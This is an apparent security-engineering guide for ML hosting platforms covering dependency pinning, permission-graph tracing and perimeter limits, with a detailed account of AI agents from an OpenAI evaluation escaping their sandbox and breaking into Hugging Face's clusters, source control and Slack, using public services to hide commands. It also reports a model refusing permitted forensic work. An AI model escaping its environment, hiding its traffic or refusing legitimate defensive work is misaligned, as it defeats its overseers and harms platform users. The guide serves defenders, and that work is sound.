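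PyPI recommends a lock file that lists the version and cryptographic hash of every Python dependency, whereas the common `pip freeze` command records only the versions. Users also need to check that the pin covers all the code they load. In Transformers, for example, a model can take its Python code from a second repository, which needs its own pin. Pinning can't control a script that fetches new commands each time it runs, as the fake Privacy Filter did.

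The main drawback of pinning is that software doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates the pinned version. A useful compromise is a **waiting period**, where the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases, since PyPI quarantined each in under four hours. PyPI advises exempting urgent security fixes from the wait. A waiting period also depends on someone else examining new releases first. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, and if everyone waited three days, PyPI would have to rely more on researchers who scan new packages.

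**A dependency mirror**, an internal copy of approved packages and models, lets the operator apply these rules to all 2,000 tenants at once. It also keeps pinned models available after their publishers delete them. The mirror has to remove packages promptly when PyPI does, or it will keep distributing malware that PyPI has taken down. Jobs must not be able to write to the mirror. Installers should use only the mirror, because an installer that also searches PyPI may pick a stranger's package with the same name as an internal one.

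**Signatures and provenance records** help users check where a file came from. A signature identifies the publisher, and a provenance record adds which repository and build process produced the file. Neither proves that the file is safe. Socket, another security company, points out that the first two malicious Ultralytics releases had valid provenance records because the project's real build system had produced those releases.

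From the records, investigators could still see at once that the attackers had gone through the build system rather than used a stolen token. The last two releases had no such records, which showed that the attackers had used a stolen token instead. The missing records would have protected users only if their installers had refused packages without them, and PyPI noted at the time that tools did not yet do this.

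PyPI also encourages projects to replace permanent publishing tokens with Trusted Publishers, under which the build system receives a short-lived credential. LiteLLM and Telnyx both switched after the attacks. Projects that switch should also revoke their old tokens, which Ultralytics had not done.

Human review is too slow to cover everything tenants upload, so the operator should reserve it for changes that affect many people. On the example platform, these are changes to the standard container images, the build workflows and any package or extension that all jobs load. Reviewers need to examine the finished package as well as its source, since the two can differ. At least one approval should come from a person whose credentials the build system doesn't hold.

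## Tracing what a hostile job can reach

When hostile code gets past reviews, version pins and scanners, the damage it can do depends on its reach, meaning everything the compromised job or worker can read, change or call, directly or with credentials it finds. On the example platform, the preview worker's reach includes the image registry. This access isn't visible in the preview program's code, because the permission belongs to the account the program runs under.

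### Starting inside one job

To trace what a hostile job can reach, the team picks one execution point from its inventory and opens a command shell there, using the real workload's container image, account and network. A test from an administrator's laptop would be misleading because the laptop has different permissions. The team then looks in eight places.

| Where to look | What to write down |
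|---|---|
| Files | Source code, settings, mounted storage and any keys or tokens |
| Environment variables | Passwords and tokens that the operator passes to the program when it starts |
| Workload identity | Everything the account may do in the cluster and the cloud |
| Metadata service | Whether it answers, and which credentials it returns |
| Internal network | Databases, dashboards and control-plane addresses that accept a connection |
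| Registry | Which images the job can download and which it can replace |
| Queues | Whether the job can read other tenants' tasks, or add tasks for a more powerful worker |
| Node | Host mounts, privileged mode and local sockets that control other containers |

The team should test each item, because much of a job's reach comes from default settings that no design document mentions. Some tests change nothing. For example, Kubernetes can list what the current account may do, and many AWS operations have a dry-run setting that checks the caller's permission without carrying out the operation. When a test has to change something, the team can use an image or file created for the purpose.

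Each thing the team finds becomes a new starting point. A database password leads to the database, which may contain more passwords, so the team goes through the list again from there. The team stops when a full round turns up nothing new.

A team that stops tracing once it has listed the credentials a job can reach may miss the systems those credentials expose. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises an attack that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker exploited a flaw in a public notebook server running Marimo, an alternative to Jupyter, and found two cloud credentials on the machine. The attacker used them to open a store of secrets, found a private key there for logging in to another server, and within an hour had copied a database.

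Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes an attack through the same Marimo flaw on 29 May. The intruder found the Docker socket, a local connection for controlling the machine's containers. Anyone who can use this socket can normally start a container with full access to the machine. The intruder then obtained Kubernetes credentials.

The list should also include old credentials. *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company GitGuardian got into 44 live Kubernetes clusters with leaked secrets, and that 30% had been exposed for more than two years. The team should note how long each credential stays valid, since an attacker can copy it and keep using it after the job ends.

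A platform may have dozens of execution points, but the team can use one trace for all those that have the same account, network and files, because their reach is the same. On the example platform, all the background workers share one account, so one trace covers most of what any of them could do.

### A graph of permissions

The team can draw its findings as a graph. Each point is something an attacker could hold, such as a running process, a credential or a tenant's data. Each arrow is a permission that lets someone who holds one thing gain another. The arrows need careful labels because the operator can change the permissions they represent. For example, the platform has to keep its image registry, but the preview worker doesn't need write access to it.

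The table lists the arrows from the preview worker to the tenants' data.

| The attacker holds | Permission | The attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the preview worker | The worker can read its own account's token | The worker account |
| The worker account | It may write to the image registry | Control of the standard job image |
| The standard job image | Every job starts from it | Code in every tenant's next job |
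| Code in a job | Every job receives the storage credential | The storage credential |
| The storage credential | It may read every tenant's files | The data of 2,000 tenants |

An attacker who starts in a notebook needs to follow only the last two arrows. Giving each tenant a separate storage credential would confine that attacker to the notebook owner's files. It would do much less against an attacker in the preview worker, who could still put code into every tenant's job and collect the 2,000 credentials as the jobs started. The team would discover this only by tracing again from both starting points after the change.

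Some steps require two things at once, such as a key and the name of the system that accepts it. The team can write each permission as a rule (P, g), which means that an attacker who holds everything in the set P can gain g. If R₀ is the set of things the attacker holds at the start, each round of tracing gives

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {g : there is a rule (P, g) with P ⊆ Rₖ}

A job's reach is the set of items collected once a round adds nothing new. Each earlier round adds at least one item, so a platform with n items needs at most n rounds of growth. The result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or the order in which they try things.

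The calculation may overstate what a real intruder can reach, because the intruder may miss some of the arrows. It understates it if the list of rules is incomplete, and it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. The team can add suspected flaws as dotted arrows. The most useful one runs from a container to its node and represents a container escape. Once tenants on the example platform have separate storage credentials, an escape immediately exposes the 50 or so tenants on one node, while the registry permission exposes all 2,000 without any escape.

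Tracing backwards from the most powerful accounts also helps. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* suggests asking which accounts belong to `system:masters`, the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights over a cluster, and why. The list should be very short, and each account on it is worth tracing back to every job or worker that could obtain its credentials.

### An uploaded model and an uploaded app, 2024

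In 2024, researchers at Wiz traced what submissions to Hugging Face could reach and worked with the company on fixes. They began with the Inference API, which lets people try a model from its page on the site.

The researchers copied a legitimate language model, altered its pickle file so that loading it ran their code, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked those it considered dangerous, but still ran them for users because the format was so common. The code ran when the researchers queried the model. They then made a version that answered questions normally but ran a command when a question contained a preset keyword.

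The model was running in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. From there the researchers went further in four steps:

1. The pod could contact its node's metadata service, which returned the node's cloud credentials.
2. AWS allows anyone with such credentials to obtain a Kubernetes token, provided they know the cluster's name. The researchers guessed a few names without success.
3. The node's credentials also carried a default permission to list virtual machines. A label on the machines gave the cluster's name.
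4. With the token, the researchers could act as the node. They listed all the pods in the cluster and read the secrets associated with their own.

Wiz found that an attacker could use these secrets to move further through the cluster. In its short summary, Wiz says that the researchers accessed other customers' models, datasets and applications, but in its longer account it says only that they could have done so. Wiz also calls the attack a container escape, although every step it describes used a permission that the platform had granted and none exploited a flaw in the container. One of these permissions, to list virtual machines, looks harmless until an attacker combines it with the node's credentials.

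The researchers then examined Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. The user supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container image. Some instructions run during the build, and another sets the program that runs when the container starts.

The researchers first put their code in the start-up instruction, where it ran in a restrictive, well-isolated environment. When they moved the code to a build instruction, it ran on a different machine connected to an internal image registry. The registry also served other customers, and the researchers could download or overwrite every image available there. A hostile app could therefore have replaced other users' apps.

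The same file from the same account was well contained at one execution point and dangerous at another, so a team that traced only the running application would have concluded that Spaces was safe. Wiz recommended blocking pods from reaching the metadata service and requiring a login even for internal registries.

### July 2026: a dataset that read the worker's files

Two years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through its dataset workers and used the metadata service for the same purpose. The agents came from an OpenAI evaluation and had left its test environment.

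The recorded activity runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, according to its summary, which Schneier quotes. noze gives the daily counts.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Kubernetes clusters and internal network |
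| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source control |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Hatagale points out in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that only about two and a half of these days involved Hugging Face's own systems. Most of the actions failed.

The agents worked from a third party's code sandbox, which had no direct connection to Hugging Face's clusters. They sent instructions by uploading datasets with malicious configurations for a worker to process, then read the output through Hugging Face's public interface. Any worker that handles uploads and publishes results has the permissions this requires.

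The agents first tried to make a worker fetch credentials from the metadata service, but the dataset library had a list of permitted web addresses and rejected the request. They then used HDF5's external file references to point to files on the worker itself. The list did not apply to these because local files have no web address. The worker returned its source code and its environment variables, which included secrets and tokens.

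This step relied on an ordinary permission, since a program can normally read its own environment, and Hugging Face had put credentials there. The agents now had those credentials and had learned from the source code how the loader worked. The loader also evaluated Jinja2 templates in a field that should have held a number, and the agents used this to run Python in a production worker.

Hugging Face's two accounts of the entry differ. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported two ways of executing code: a dataset loader that ran remote code, and the template injection. On 27 July, it published a much longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the summary that Schneier quotes, the HDF5 file read replaces the remote-code loader, and only the template injection executed code.

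Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* attributes the changes in the public account to changes in the evidence. That is plausible, since the disclosure appeared three days after the attack ended. But an operator who relied on the disclosure might have turned off remote dataset scripts and considered the problem solved, while attackers could still make its workers expose local files.

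### From one worker to several clusters

Hatagale reports that the agents took about 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to having administrator rights on several clusters. They gained those rights late on Saturday evening, so the template injection probably first worked that morning.

Code running inside the worker could contact the metadata service directly, bypassing the dataset library and its list of permitted addresses. The service returned the node's cloud credentials, which the agents turned into a token that let them act as the node, much as Wiz's researchers had. The permission that made this possible was the worker's network access to the metadata service. Hatagale notes that this access usually remains because nobody has decided whether to allow it.

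One limit on a node's identity is NodeRestriction, which Amazon's Kubernetes service turns on by default. The security firm Calif struggled with it when trying a similar attack from a pod. But a node can request tokens for the service accounts of pods that run on it, and these accounts may have wider rights than the node.

The agents requested tokens for the storage driver, the program that attaches disks to pods. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the tokens were valid for 24 hours. The agents then queried Kubernetes for the permissions of the driver's account, as a tracing team would, and found that the account could create pods anywhere in the cluster.

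At 19:53 UTC the agents created a privileged pod with the node's file system mounted, which gave them full control of the node. They could do this because the storage driver was allowed to create pods and no admission rule blocked privileged ones. The agents then spread to eleven nodes and arranged for their pods to come back if deleted.

They could also read the cluster's secrets. One secret object contained 136 keys, so anyone who could read it gained the permissions of all 136. They used two of the keys to get beyond the cluster.

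One was a reusable key that Hugging Face intended for its automated testing system. Anyone who held it could add machines to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale's software. The agents first used the key at 21:23 UTC. Tailscale reports that they enrolled 181 nodes in total and exploited no flaw in its software.

The other key belonged to an internal connector, a service that gives access to several clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all of them and had mistakenly placed its account in `system:masters`. The security company Anzenna reports that the connector also returned its full list of destinations, including the clusters' addresses and certificates, in response to one request. At 22:43 UTC the agents used the connector's credential and gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

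Hugging Face needed both to split the credential by cluster and to remove the account from `system:masters`. Splitting the credential would have confined a thief to one cluster, but with unrestricted rights there. If Hugging Face had only removed the account from the group, the thief would have had limited rights but could still have used the credential in every cluster.

noze argues that the attack succeeded through identities rather than code. This is right for everything after the dataset worker. The agents needed flaws in the loader to get that far, but afterwards they mostly used valid credentials for operations that Hugging Face's systems allowed. Installing every available software update would have left almost all of these permissions in place.

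None of the weaknesses was unusual. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can try thousands of dead ends with little effort, so a team should include an arrow on its graph even if a person would need several tedious days to find it.

### Source control and customer data

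The cluster's secrets also included a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With this key, the agents could issue themselves valid tokens whenever they wanted, so revoking the tokens they had already used would not have stopped them.

The agents also obtained credentials for a GitHub App, an automated account with permission to change code and open pull requests (proposed changes) in Hugging Face's internal repositories. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) describes how the agents opened pull requests to start the company's build system and collect more credentials from it. Rules about what the build system could execute blocked these attempts.

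Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access to source control. Its review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and the published container images and packages matched their expected hashes. Dubach calls such results bounded findings, because someone may have been able to alter a package even though no altered one was released. The write access belongs on the graph even though the review found no sign that the agents had used it.

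The agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which appear to contain challenges and solutions from the evaluation they were taking. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset service. They also read that service's internal database but did not write to it, and noze reports that network logs ruled out bulk copying.

The agents were looking for the answers to a test, so what they took is a poor measure of what they could have taken. A thief with the same access would probably have searched private models and customer data. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who was struck that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run. Hatagale adds that the cloud's access rules denied every real attempt to change anything.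 Those denials suggest that at least some boundaries would have held against a more destructive intruder.

The agents got information out through public services and never set up a server of their own. They left commands and results on text-sharing sites, at more than 100 single-use addresses of a service that records web requests, and in datasets on Hugging Face. Only 56 of the actions, about 0.3%, involved taking data out. The dataset workers could write to the hub, so the agents could hide stolen information in what looked like an ordinary dataset. A trace should therefore record where a job can publish its output as well as what it can read.

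*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside analysis by Swarm traces published in September 2026, reports that the agents also searched Hugging Face's internal chat system, Slack, for information about their evaluation. The analysis draws on more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left behind public short links, and Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched evidence from its own investigation. The code shows what the agents tried to do, but not always whether it worked. Even so, chat systems are easy to leave off a graph of a machine-learning platform, and employees often share passwords in them.

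### Alerts without a page

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems raised alerts during the intrusion, but accounts disagree about what went wrong next. noze reports that the alerts were never correlated, so nobody recognised them as parts of one attack. ZenML, Hatagale and Anzenna report that Hugging Face's AI-based security system correlated them but ranked the result too low to page the on-call team.

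The second version is more convincing. Hugging Face said in its July disclosure that correlating signals had flagged the compromise. It has also changed its alerting so that a high-severity alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which fits a failure to escalate.

The delay mattered because the attack sped up on a Saturday. The agents' last recorded action came about 39 and a half hours after they gained administrator rights on the two clusters. More than 5,000 of the recovered actions fall in that period, including the work on source control that noze dates to Sunday. A responder on Saturday evening might have prevented the work on source control. Once the security team was involved, it found the part of the dataset service that the agents had used, shut it down and cut off internal network access.

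Elastic lists some signs that distinguish agents like these from a careful human intruder. The agents repeated commands that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed ones and left encryption keys behind. Elastic recommends using such signs as supporting evidence and basing alerts on outcomes, such as a worker reading credentials or someone using those credentials from an unfamiliar place. This seems sensible, since a more careful agent could avoid the clumsy behaviour but would still need the credentials. Many of these outcomes correspond to arrows on the graph, so the team can check which alert would fire if an attacker used each arrow.

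Hugging Face then had to work out which credentials the agents had taken. The agents had split, scrambled and compressed much of the stolen data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of the analysis because of their safety guardrails, Forlini reports. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. The model helped investigators recover the encryption key, which the agents had leaked in the logs, and decode the rest.

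If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials identified in its first search, three-quarters of the secrets it later found could have remained valid. Working from a graph made before an attack is safer, because the operator can replace every credential the compromised worker could reach without waiting to learn which ones the intruder used.

### Hugging Face's repairs

ZenML gives the most complete list of fixes, and Hugging Face's disclosure adds stricter admission controls. The table matches these measures to the weaknesses the agents exploited.

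| What the agents used | What Hugging Face changed |
|---|---|
| Templates in dataset configurations | Stopped evaluating them |
| Workers' access to the metadata service | Blocked it for all workloads |
| Permission to start privileged pods | Introduced stricter admission controls |
| Long-lived keys and passwords | Replaced them, even for clusters without direct access by the agents, and moved more services to workload identities |
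| One connector credential for several clusters | Issued a separate credential for each cluster |
| The connector's full list of clusters | Stopped returning it to a single client |
| Valid tokens in unexpected places | Added tools to flag their use |

The company also closed the file-reading flaw and rebuilt the compromised core clusters from scratch. Rebuilding was a sensible precaution because an intruder with full control of a node can hide programs there and alter the records that would reveal them.

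Blocking the metadata service removed a step that both Wiz's researchers and the agents had relied on. Wiz had recommended this in 2024, but according to noze, Hugging Face blocked access across the whole cluster only after the 2026 attack. The inference servers and the dataset workers were different services, so a fix to one may never have been applied to the other. An operator who finds a dangerous permission while tracing one service should check every other service for it.

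No single repair in the table would have been enough. If the metadata service had been blocked, for example, the agents would still have had the secrets from the worker's environment variables, which they obtained before running any code, and might have used them to find another way into the cluster. After making such a repair, an operator should trace again from the same worker, starting with the credentials still there.

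## What perimeter and web-application defences can and cannot stop

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got their code onto its workers by uploading datasets, which the site lets everyone do. Perimeter defences are controls at the outer edge of a system, such as logins and firewalls. Most of them check for requests that break the rules, and an upload from a signed-in user does not break any.

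Suppose a tenant on the example platform signs in and uploads a 5 GB model containing hostile code that runs when the model is loaded. Each standard defence checks a different aspect of the upload, and none of these checks gives good grounds for blocking it.

### Logins and authorisation

A login establishes who is making a request. Multi-factor authentication requires another proof besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. Together they work well against credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from one site on others.

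Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a tenant with a hostile model, because the tenant logs in to their own account with their own phone. It also protects people better than it protects programs. An automated training pipeline can't type in a code, so it uses an access token, and anyone who copies the token can usually use it without a second proof of identity.

A missing login can still have serious consequences. The July agents worked from a code sandbox outside Hugging Face. Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, explains in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that they got access because one of Modal's customers had published an address where anyone on the internet could run code without logging in. Bubna maintains that Modal's own isolation held. A login would have closed this route, although the agents might have found another.

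Authorisation is separate from login and checks whether a user may perform a particular action. If a logged-in tenant changes the model number in a web address and receives someone else's model, the authorisation check has failed. A firewall is unlikely to block the request, because it is well formed and comes from a real customer. The platform's own code therefore has to check authorisation on every call to its programming interface (API), including calls that start jobs, choose container images or fetch cached previews.

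### How much of a model a web application firewall reads

A web application firewall (WAF) examines web requests before they reach the application and blocks those that match its rules. Typical rules detect fragments of database commands, or scripts that would run in another user's browser. These attacks are usually short pieces of text.

Model files are mostly binary and much larger than the part of a request that a web application firewall inspects. Hugging Face's *Xet* describes typical model and dataset files as gigabytes or larger, and its *Storage limits* recommends keeping each file under 200 GB. AWS's firewall inspects at most the first 64 KB of a request's body, and only 8 KB if the request arrives through AWS's Application Load Balancer. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) lists a limit of 128 KB for business customers, and paying customers can ask for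 1 MB.

The highest AWS limit allows inspection of 65,536 bytes of a 5 GB model, or about 0.0013%. The table shows the percentages for the other limits.

| Firewall setting | Inspected | Share of a 5 GB model | One byte in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Application Load Balancer | 8 KB | 0.00016% | 610,000 |
| AWS, CloudFront and several other services, default | 16 KB | 0.00033% | 305,000 |
| AWS, the same services, maximum | 64 KB | 0.0013% | 76,000 |
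| Cloudflare, Enterprise | 128 KB | 0.0026% | 38,000 |
| Cloudflare, on request | 1 MB | 0.021% | 4,800 |

Such limits exist partly to save memory, because Cloudflare's proxy holds the request body in memory during analysis (Cloudflare, 2025). With a 128 KB limit, 10,000 simultaneous uploads need about 1.3 GB of memory across the network. Holding complete 5 GB models instead would take 50 TB.

When AWS's firewall allows a request, it passes on the whole body, including the part past the inspection limit. An operator can block oversized requests instead, but on a model platform this would block nearly every model. AWS recommends explicitly allowing the large requests that a service needs and blocking the others, and acknowledges that the firewall can't fully inspect the ones it allows. This is workable for an online shop with one page for uploading photographs, but on a model hub the allowed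 requests would include most of what the operator is worried about.

Many large uploads arrive in pieces. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* describes how the user's software splits a file into chunks of about 64 KB, and the storage system keeps only the chunks it doesn't already have. A 5 GB model becomes roughly 76,000 chunks. A firewall that examines each request separately therefore never inspects the assembled file.

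Higher limits can cause more false alarms. In December 2025 Cloudflare tried to raise the limit to 1 MB for all its customers, but went back to 128 KB for Enterprise customers after a surge in false alarms. Some increase is expected because a longer input has more places where a rule can match by accident. A given four-byte sequence appears about 1.2 times on average in 5 GB of random bytes (5 × 10⁹ ÷ 2³²), but only about once in 33,000 requests if each contains 128 KB of random bytes. Real rules use longer patterns and model weights aren't random, so this is only a rough guide.

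Even if a firewall scanned the entire model, most of its rules would be the wrong ones, because they match patterns such as database commands, which don't resemble a pickle instruction that calls a Python function. Some providers also offer antivirus scans for uploads. Cloudflare's scan detects files in a request without relying on the sender's label, but it skips several text formats, including JSON and CSV. Model settings often come as JSON and datasets as CSV, so the scan covers only part of what tenants upload.

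### Why a valid file can still be dangerous

Input validation checks that data has the expected form before a program uses it. A front end might require a file name without directory separators, a memory limit between 1 and 64 GB and a file smaller than the tenant's quota. These checks prevent many ordinary bugs, but they are less useful for model and dataset files, because the effect of opening one depends on the program that opens it.

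One of the July attack files made Hugging Face's worker return its own local files. Accounts disagree about whether that file was valid. flyingpenguin's *Hugging Face OpenAI Five Whys* describes it as malformed and argues that a single validation call would have caught it. Heber (2026) writes in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* that the agents uploaded valid HDF5 files. As head of the organisation that maintains the format, Heber is the better authority. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* adds that the feature the agents used, which lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere, has existed since version 1.0.0.

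The disagreement affects which check an operator should build. A check for damaged files would have accepted these, which were undamaged. A useful check would have rejected any file that referred to something outside itself. The path in the file was only text while in storage. It became a request for the worker's secrets when the HDF5 library opened the file, because the library runs with the permissions of the service using it.

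Hugging Face changed how its software handles external references in HDF5 files, but the HDF5 library stayed the same. Other services that open HDF5 files from untrusted users may therefore need a similar change. The HDF Group is working towards a profile for untrusted files that would block external references by default.

Validation would probably have worked better against the agents' other way in, a template placed in a field that should have held a number. A loader that accepted only digits would have rejected it. But someone has to write that rule in the loader, or with knowledge of how it works, because a general front-end check wouldn't require a number in that field. flyingpenguin similarly recommends checking content at the point where a program interprets it. That seems right, and it means the team that maintains the dataset worker has to be responsible for the check.

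The front end also examines an upload only once, when it arrives. A worker may open the file minutes later, and a model server may open it again a month later with a newer version of the library. The file itself may contain very little of the attack. noze reports that the July agents kept their second-stage programs on text-sharing and file-sharing sites and fetched them once they had a foothold. Hugging Face would not have found those programs by examining the uploads, however carefully.

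### An allowlist that covered only web addresses

A URL allowlist limits which web addresses a program may fetch data from. It is mainly meant to prevent server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gives a server an address and the server fetches something the attacker couldn't reach directly, such as credentials from the metadata service.

The address allowlist in Hugging Face's dataset library worked as intended in July. Forkast reports that the allowlist rejected every address outside the platform, including the metadata service, but didn't cover the local file paths that the agents tried next.

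An allowlist in a library restricts only requests made through that library, so it didn't restrict the agents' own code running in the worker. To restrict all requests from the worker, the operator needs a network rule enforced outside the process.

According to flyingpenguin, the developers had added the guard only a few weeks before the attack. It also reports that one person both wrote and approved a risky change to this part of the loader, because the team had filed it as routine data management, while a later change to the same workers, labelled as security work, got reviewers within minutes. If that is accurate, a simple improvement would be to require a second reviewer for any code that opens untrusted files, however the change is labelled.

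### Commands through reputable services

A network firewall allows or blocks connections according to their addresses, ports and protocols. It can keep outsiders away from databases, dashboards and notebook servers that should be internal. It cannot keep out a hostile model, because the model arrives through the same port as every other upload and its code then runs inside the firewall.

Firewalls also restrict outgoing traffic, but the software that handles permitted traffic may have flaws. OpenAI's test environment gave the July agents access to a proxy that kept copies of software packages. The proxy was one of their main permitted routes to the internet, according to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes, and they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it.

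Domain-reputation filtering blocks connections to internet domains with a bad history, and sometimes to very new ones. It stops much common malware, which often contacts a server that researchers have already listed. The July agents instead sent their traffic through public services. noze points out that these services do not trigger reputation filters because they have excellent reputations.

Some of this traffic went through Hugging Face itself. The agents used public datasets as dead drops, hiding compressed data in the datasets' commits and branches for later collection. HiddenLayer (2026) independently identified two public repositories used this way. When direct outbound connections were blocked, the agents relayed their traffic through a Hugging Face Spaces app that forwarded anyone's web requests.

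noze describes a simple message format that the agents used across all these channels. Each message carried a type, a channel, a sequence number and a checksum, along with its compressed content. It could travel in a web address, a dataset commit or the text of an error message. Blocking one service would therefore have cost the agents little, since they could send the same message through another.

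Elastic recommends watching for workers that contact a domain for the first time. This is a better test than the domain's reputation, because a dataset worker has few legitimate reasons to visit a text-sharing site, even a reputable one. The test works poorly for the platform's own domain, where workers routinely publish results. Blocking that domain would stop their normal work, so the operator has to restrict what each worker may write there.

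### What the perimeter is still good for

The perimeter didn't contain code running in a worker, but perimeter defences still affected the attack. The agents launched it from a system that someone had left without a login, and the allowlist blocked their preferred route to the cloud credentials. Hugging Face ended the intrusion partly by cutting off internal network access. Forkast therefore goes too far in concluding that "Network-perimeter defense was irrelevant to this attack".

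A network perimeter can stop other attacks before the attacker submits anything. A closed network would have kept the ShadowRay attackers away from clusters that accepted jobs without a login. The Marimo notebook servers that attackers exploited in May 2026 would also have been much harder to attack if their operators had kept them off the open internet.

An intrusion that Unit 42 investigated led to unauthorised software builds and gave the attacker the master keys for the victim's cloud AI systems. According to SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network*, the attacker got in through a public API endpoint and finished in under ten hours, compared with about two weeks for human operators. Unit 42 found that the attack required no new vulnerability. When attacks move this quickly, platform operators have less time to correct ordinary mistakes at the perimeter.

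WAFs are most useful when a flaw in common web software becomes public and thousands of sites have yet to install the fix. Cloudflare tried to raise its inspection limit to 1 MB in response to a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for websites. It chose that size because a popular framework built on React accepts requests of up to 1 MB by default. The firewall could then have inspected an entire ordinary request, but uploaded models have no comparable size limit.

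The same episode showed the risk of putting one control in front of everything. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so Cloudflare switched it off, which triggered an old bug. For about 25 minutes, websites that account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

Perimeter defences also reduce the chance that hostile code arrives. On the example platform, with a yearly risk of one in 1,000 per tenant, that chance was about 86%. If better logins and limits on bulk registration halved the risk per tenant, the chance would fall to 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The operator would have fewer incidents to investigate, but the threat model would still need the insider-start assumption.

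The table sets out what a threat model can assume from each defence if the operator has configured and tested it properly.

| Defence | Reasonable claim | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Login with a second factor | A leaked password alone doesn't open an account | Signed-in users and their tokens are safe |
| API authorisation | Each tenant's calls reach only that tenant's resources | Code inside a worker faces the same limits |
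| Web application firewall | Many known attacks on the web front end fail | The firewall has checked uploaded models |
| Input validation | The front end rejects data that breaks its stated rules | A valid file is safe in every program that opens it |
| URL allowlist | The library fetches only from approved addresses | The worker can't read local files or open other connections |
| Network firewall | Outsiders can't connect to internal services | Tenants' jobs can't connect to them |
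| Reputation filtering | Jobs can't contact domains on the blocklist | Stolen data can't leave |

### Zero trust and valid identities

A security team that accepts these limits may propose moving the checks inside the network, an approach called zero-trust architecture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set it out in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). Under this approach, a program is not trusted just because it is on the internal network. It has to prove its identity and its right to each resource in every session, and it gets only the access its task needs.

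NIST divides access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection based on that decision, and a policy enforcement point sits between the program and the resource. If the example platform adopted this design, a hostile notebook could no longer open an internal dashboard just because the two share a network. Praetorian's testers reached internal databases from a trial account, which this design would have made much harder.

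The compromised preview worker could still overwrite the standard job image, because its account has permission to write to the registry. The policy engine would grant access because the credential is genuine and has the required permission. It cannot distinguish the attacker's instructions from the operator's program, since both use the worker's identity.

Several checks inside Hugging Face's network did not help for this reason. Forkast reports that the July agents logged in to an internal database with a password from the worker's environment and later signed identity tokens with a stolen key. More frequent identity checks would have made little difference, since the agents could supply the proof required.

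NIST acknowledges that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to use. Its design calls for access decisions that also consider context, such as where a request comes from and whether the behaviour is normal for that account. These checks can catch a stolen token used from an unfamiliar machine, but they are less likely to catch hostile code that stays in the worker and makes the same kinds of requests the worker normally makes.

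Zero trust therefore limits the damage more when permissions are narrower. flyingpenguin argues that other systems should trust the machines most exposed to untrusted data the least, and reports that Hugging Face's dataset workers had a credential they never needed. On the example platform, the control plane could give the preview worker a credential that opens one dataset and expires after ten minutes. Hostile code in that dataset could then use the credential to read only its author's own upload, instead of the files of 2,000 tenants.

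These checks apply only to requests for resources. Code that attacks the kernel of its own node doesn't make such a request, so the policy engine can't block it.

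## Choosing isolation and privileges for hostile jobs

A job on the example platform shares its node's processor, memory and kernel with the jobs of about 50 tenants. The operator must decide how strongly to isolate each job from the node and the other jobs, and then which credentials and network connections to let it keep.

### From containers to dedicated nodes

The Linux kernel restricts an ordinary container in three main ways. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections the container can see, cgroups limit how much memory and processor time it can use, and seccomp filters limit which system calls (requests to the kernel) it can make. Every container on a node still sends its system calls to the same kernel. As Moore and Zenla explain in *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), container escapes usually include an exploit against that kernel.

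AI agents can now carry out such escapes. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) summarises an OpenAI technical report on the agents behind the July attack. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's own systems adapted a published kernel vulnerability, escaped from a container and took control of the node. Operators who rely on containers alone therefore have to patch every node's kernel very quickly.

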